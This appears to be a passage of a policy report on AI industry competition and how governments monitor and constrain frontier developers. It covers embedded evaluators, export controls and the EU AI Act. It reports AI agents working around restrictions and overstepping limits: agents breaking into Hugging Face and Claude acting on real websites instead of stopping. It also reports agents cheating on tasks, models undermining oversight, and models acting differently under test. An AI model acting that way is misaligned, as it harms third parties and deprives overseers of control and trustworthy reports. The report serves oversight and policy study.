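TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of what the company called streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological risks and hacking, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, moved to work on the implications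 of recursive self-improvement.

There is a reasonable case for such an arrangement, because it puts people who assess a risk next to the engineers who can act on it, whereas a central team's warnings may go unread. But no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, one on controlling AI systems smarter than people and one on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that OpenAI's head of safety systems and head of ethics had both recently left. The newsletter Obsolete had reported in 2025 that the company's alignment lead and safety lead had both left within the previous year.

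The reorganisation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI gave up safety to keep up with rivals. The stated reason concerned a share sale, nobody seems to have lost their job, and within days the company slowed a model on safety grounds. The slowdown and the training pauses are stronger evidence in the other direction, because they delayed OpenAI's work, but they don't refute the economists' models. Even the racing developers in Gan's model will accept a month's delay if it removes enough of the danger from their own systems, and a company whose agents have just attacked a third party has good reason to raise its estimate of that danger. It also has legal risk and future shareholders to consider.

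Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came before the break-in. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations, so that they could start repairing their systems before such abilities became widespread. That meant giving up sales. By November, Anthropic had a way to recover many of those sales. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

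A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research and stay just as far ahead. In Gan's terms, the company gives up some of the income from serving customers but none of its capability research, so a limited release is weak evidence of whether a developer would slow development.

Anthropic's decision in October to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations affected its own work more directly. It did so after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Testing agents without the internet presumably makes some tests slower or less realistic. But Anthropic didn't need to wait for its rivals to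 do the same, and it still released new models the next month.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety as well as erode it, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and other companies can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

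Recruits and customers change the payoff from cutting corners. If caution attracts talented engineers, a company that cuts corners loses people it needs to win. This incentive doesn't depend on rivals having good intentions, so it is more credible than an appeal to conscience.

Amodei's evidence about recruits is hard to check, because he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 offers better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU now require such frameworks by law. But governments probably deserve some credit for the spread, since many of the other frameworks followed the 2024 Seoul summit.

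Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for other companies. The White House Accord then called for similar steps across the industry, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. This may be a race to the top, but OpenAI may also have been responding to the Accord.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it had expected that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached that level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies might have answered the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies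 finished.

Recruits and customers can reward only the practices they can see, and rivals are more likely to copy a practice if it is inexpensive. A published framework is both visible and inexpensive. Spending six more months on safety research is neither, and it gives rivals a lead that could be worth far more than a few good hires. Bad examples can also spread. Once a company known for its caution has made its promises conditional on what its rivals do, others can more easily do the same.

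Amodei partly accepts a deeper objection. A company at the front has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In Gan's model, a third developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so a careful newcomer would have to make the others much safer to offset the risk it adds by joining.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Judging that claim requires a comparison with a world in which Anthropic never existed, which nobody can observe. In that world, its founders might have made a rival safer from within, or they might only have helped it go faster. By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. He wrote that developers must also improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun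 to speed up its own development and because of what had happened at Hugging Face.

### Same pressure, different conduct

Companies in similar positions have behaved differently in some respects, so competitive pressure does not fully determine what they do. Of the framework revisions in Zhu's study, Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its seven, while xAI published no account of any of its four. Google DeepMind's latest revision and Meta's strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's biggest rewrites weakened far more than they strengthened.

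Their products differ too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low rates come from leading competitors, so a company whose agent cheats half the time can't easily claim that competition prevents it from doing better.

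However, the tracker can't show which company cares most about safety. Google has one model near the top and another at the bottom, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Differences in competitive position between companies can't explain that gap, but differences in the models' size, age or training might. A company may also achieve a low rate without sacrificing anything, since customers don't want agents that cheat. And 25 scenarios can't establish how an agent will behave elsewhere. OpenAI has the best score only months after its agents caused the industry's most notorious incident.

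These differences in conduct are hard to interpret because no two developers are under exactly the same pressure. A company with a comfortable lead or a profitable search engine can withstand delays that might ruin a smaller one, and some chief executives think the danger is much greater than others do. The differences in conduct rule out the claim that competition dictates everything, but they don't prove that every company could have been as careful as the most careful one.

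The companies also differ much less in their speed than in their other conduct. OpenAI's pauses were temporary, and Anthropic kept developing the models it withheld from the public. Neither company has accepted a lasting slowdown while its rivals carried on, as theoretical models of racing would predict. Competition is therefore a much better excuse for a developer's pace than for how it treats its promises. For example, a developer can publish an honest list of changes to its safety framework with almost no effort and without giving any rival a lead.

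## How can governments learn what frontier developers are doing?

A frontier developer learns what its next model can do before anyone outside the company does. Foresight is a government's ability to know what models developers are building, and what those models will be able to do, before they are released. A government that had no warning has some excuse for being unprepared, but the excuse is weak if it could have arranged to be warned.

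### Reporting triggered by compute

The simplest way is to require developers to report large training runs. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a developer had to notify the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences). It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Reporting was compulsory because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

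Compute is a convenient trigger for reporting because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude measure of danger. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, and its developer would not have to report it.

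Companies sent these reports in confidence, so outsiders can't judge how much officials learned from them. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but hadn't finished it when the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Unlike most later tools, the reporting duty applied during training, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model to itself.

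### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is much less than the cost of training a leading model.

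New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature agreed to amend it so that it largely matches California's law. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

President Trump has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so a court would have to strike it down or Congress would have to override it.

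The published frameworks made it possible to trace how companies had weakened their promises, but they are much less useful as advance warning. A report that appears on the day of a model's release gives nobody time to prepare, and the developer decides which tests to run and how to describe the results. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, now wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

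### Testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release with their developers' agreement, but no law obliges developers to take part. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models with it, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), but Google, Microsoft and xAI did not agree until May 2026.

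On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which made pre-release review more formal. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities. If a model does well enough on them, the director of the National Security Agency can designate it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, and afterwards release the model to "trusted partners" chosen with officials before selling it more widely.

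Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that stays out faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues think it could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts or seeking early access to other companies' models. In practice, a request can also be close to an instruction, as OpenAI found when it had to delay GPT-5.6 after an official review.

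PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government a 90-day window, which shrank to 30 days after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May, explaining that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. So the president chose the shorter period to avoid slowing American companies down.

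Thirty days is probably enough to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but much too short for a laboratory study of whether it helps beginners make a pathogen, since Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The order's tests cover only hacking, and because they are classified, the companies and hospitals that might need to defend themselves may not see the results.

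### Eight months of simulated break-ins

AISI's work on hacking shows how much warning a testing programme can give. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

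AISI warned that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test range, The Last Ones, had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. So AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It follows many of the best practices in network defence and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no weaknesses planted by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) report the results from Zero Energy.

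| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models ran with their safeguards off and faced no defenders, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, or that it would beat an alert security team. However, 23 successes in a row are unlikely to be due to luck.

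In April AISI told people who run computer networks to expect more models like Mythos Preview, and to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. They had about seven months between the first result and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is enough time for a bank to do a lot of this work, but probably not for a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily replace.

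Officials got a more specific warning in August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI published the warning voluntarily, which gave officials about three months' notice.

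AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. If AISI had found something alarming and unexpected, it would have had very little time to persuade anyone to delay the launch.

The more important deadline may be when criminals can run an equally capable model on their own computers, without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis that put openly downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months previously. If that lag holds, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will be available for download between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its analysis doesn't predict whether open models will match the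 most recent jumps in ability, which began with Mythos Preview.

So the programme gave useful warning of the trend but almost none about the particular model. AISI could only tell others what it had found. Of those it warned, OpenAI could keep its safeguards on or withhold the model, network owners could strengthen their defences, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could urge them to act quickly.

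### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers have worked through an interface to a model that was nearly ready for release. Embedded evaluators usually work in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can check things that no test of a finished model can, such as whether a developer's monitors detect misbehavior by its own AI agents and whether staff follow up on the alerts.

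The practice is less than a year old. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

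Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a fuller arrangement on 15 October, giving METR "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Three weeks later, the team reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

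No government had published anything comparable to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the pace of research inside a frontier developer. However, the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for safety as well as business, since publishing methods for faster research would make the race worse.

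Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work year-round inside the largest American banks. The comparison is helpful, but bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report to a regulator that can penalise the bank, and the bank can neither choose nor remove them. Their findings normally stay secret from the public. METR publishes what Anthropic permits, and nothing in the announced arrangement gives the government more than that.

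OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in some detail.

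| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
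| What the evaluator can reveal about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves which staff Transluce may send and decides on each request for more access. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*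 (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some of these restrictions make sense because giving outsiders wide access is a security risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models. But security doesn't explain why an evaluator should need OpenAI's confirmation before repeating what an engineer said. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. At a later stage, they want evaluators to take such concerns to a government body when other safeguards have failed.

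Redaction would matter less if government officials could read the full evidence through a confidential channel, without rivals seeing it. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nobody has arranged to send them to CAISI or AISI, although both already handle secret information about unreleased models.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

The other source of inside information is mandatory incident reporting. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and the EU AI Act also requires incident reports. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027, so the public can't yet see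 what developers have reported.

The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. An event without injuries counts only if it causes a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived anyone, so the break-in might not have been reportable under the law's wording. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses, because these are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

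Countries also need to warn one another. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Governments can only report incidents they know about, so the hotline's usefulness would depend on what companies tell them.

Employees may tell governments what their company doesn't disclose. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign promises never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. SB 53 now forbids developers to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

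The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. That is a serious gap, because a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law. Whistleblowing also depends on what one person happens to see and is brave enough to report, so a government can't treat silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

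### Forecasts and scenarios

Governments can also anticipate AI developments themselves, which requires no law and no company's consent. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to AI that is hard to control. CFG has since written ten of its own. It recommends that governments pair scenarios with specific, quantified projections, because ministers can't easily base a budget on a scenario.

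AISI's projections of AI models' hacking abilities show how quickly such estimates can go out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Both estimates were too slow but right about the direction, and a government that had planned for the faster one would have been better prepared than one that waited for proof. Their main limitation is that they extrapolate from models AISI has tested, so they can miss a jump that has already happened inside a company.

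### Models that stay inside the company

Governments can miss problems if they only start examining models at release. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that helped break into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many dangers depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

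The June 2026 order doesn't solve this, because its 30 days are the days before a release, so it doesn't reach models that a company never plans to release. The revoked 2023 order did apply to such models. Of the American laws described here, SB 53 comes closest to replacing it, because developers send summaries of the risks from internal use. But developers write these summaries themselves and send them to an agency that usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Incident reports can also cover internal models, but only after something has gone wrong.

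Some companies voluntarily give outside evaluators broader access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes planned work at OpenAI that will include examining whether models have tried to undermine oversight during internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish any findings from that access.

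These arrangements show that outsiders can examine internal models without giving away a company's secrets, so the blind spot is technically avoidable. But they depend on the consent of the companies being examined. Amodei has proposed a law that would require developers in the country that passed it to accept embedded evaluators. The case for such a law grows stronger as AI does more AI research, because a government that tests only products before release might never learn about the models doing that research.

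## What power do governments have over frontier developers?

Leverage is a government's ability to change what a developer does. AISI had almost no leverage over OpenAI when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI decided whether and when to release the model. Other parts of government have more, because they can control access to chips, buy AI, write binding rules, run courts and own companies.

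### Chips and data centres

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that controls any one of these steps can restrict everyone who depends on it. Chips are also easier to control than software, because nobody can copy them over the internet.

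The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence before anyone ships it to China. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this authority to limit Chinese companies' access to compute, but not consistently. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began deciding case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

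Chinese developers could also rent computing power in other countries. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. But a Malaysian or Thai data centre could buy the chips itself and let a Chinese customer use them remotely. In July, a senior White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

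A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. That limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, and is far less compute than a frontier developer needs.

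The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips to serve a bank needs a licence to switch them to a Chinese AI company. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for advanced chips whoever their customers are, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

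The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the best evidence that this kind of control can change a developer's speed. People familiar with Moonshot said it expected the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. This is a forecast reported by unnamed sources, and fewer releases may not mean slower progress, because each one could be a bigger improvement. But a delay that long would be a large effect for a rule that sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

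Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is a less clear case. It planned to release its next flagship model in November but fell behind, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. The new rule could delay the flagship into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using chips more efficiently, and they can also smuggle chips or buy Chinese ones.

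Export controls restrict what leaves the United States or reaches certain foreign customers, so they don't slow an American company training a model in Texas. They may even help it, since The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and doesn't mention giving the world more time to prepare. Amodei wants these controls expanded and tightened, and his company would benefit from slower foreign rivals.

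The US government can apply export controls to models as well as chips, as it did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. But the November rule formally scrapped a Biden-era category for controlling exports of some model weights, along with most of the worldwide licensing scheme it was part of. The government would probably need a new law to slow US developers by restricting their chips.

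### Government contracts and emergency powers

A government can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet its conditions. The Pentagon, for example, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified work. This leverage comes from ordinary procurement law and works only on companies that want the business.

Governments can use emergency powers over unwilling companies. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports about large training runs, and in 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use it for nearly the opposite purpose. The Act also lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence.

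The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic, which had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

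On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

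Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She struck down the label the Pentagon had imposed under one procurement law, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

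On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second label, under a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the judges disagreed about whether a company can be a supply chain risk without bad intentions. The law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the majority replied that it could change Claude's behaviour by training each new version. They said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion, which did not include an openly stated restriction in a contract.

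For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but the ban on all other business with defence contractors is void. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

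The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a key supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Many people would also rather have elected governments than chief executives decide how an army fights. But the Pentagon's action was one of the most forceful uses of American power over a frontier developer so far, and it aimed to remove a company's safety restrictions.

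The threat also didn't work on Anthropic. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company told the appeals court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic still didn't give in, and later in the year it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The threat may have had more effect on its competitors. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

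An agency could also use the same procurement powers to promote safety, such as by buying only from developers that accept embedded evaluators or report their incidents. A company that cares about government work would have a reason to comply, but one that earns nearly all its money elsewhere could decline. Contracts are therefore better for shaping what a government buys than for setting limits on the whole industry.

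### Rules for models already on the market

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. These developers must document how their models work, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, though developers of open models are excused from some of this paperwork. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

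These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

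Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance with the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until as late as December 2027 or August 2028. That proposal didn't postpone the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use the strongest of them against a leading American company.

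A developer can avoid the EU AI Act by keeping a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from Europe a model that could handle images as well as text, blaming regulation it called unpredictable. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some of its risks but denies them its benefits, and it would not prevent an accident in an American data centre. The Act also mostly applies once a model is on the market, so it places few limits on one that a company uses only for its own research. It exempts models used exclusively for military purposes.

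### Permission before release

Under the EU AI Act, a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. Amodei's aviation-style proposal of June 2026 would let the US government block or reverse the release of a model above a compute threshold if compulsory outside tests found unacceptable risks. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

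Several American politicians have made proposals of their own. Kornbluh summarises them, and the table compares those that deal with outside checks.

| Law or proposal | Who checks the model | When | What can happen if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Mainly once the model is on the market | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
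| Amodei's proposal | A government agency or authorised private testers | Before release | The government can block or reverse the release |
| Bill by Representatives Beyer and Jacobs | Testers assigned by the government | Before release or broad internal use | The developer is liable for injuries it could reasonably have foreseen |
| Plan from experts advising California's governor | Auditors licensed by the state | Continuously | The state can order a shutdown |

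The bill and the California plan would do more than Amodei's proposal to address models that are only used inside the company, because their checks apply even if a model is never released. None of these proposals directly limits how fast a developer may develop AI. The ban on recursive self-improvement proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would come much closer to doing so.

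A regulator also needs enough skilled people to use such powers well. According to Kornbluh, the US government's testing centre has an annual budget of about $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. A licensing body with so few staff would either delay releases needlessly or approve models it hadn't properly examined.

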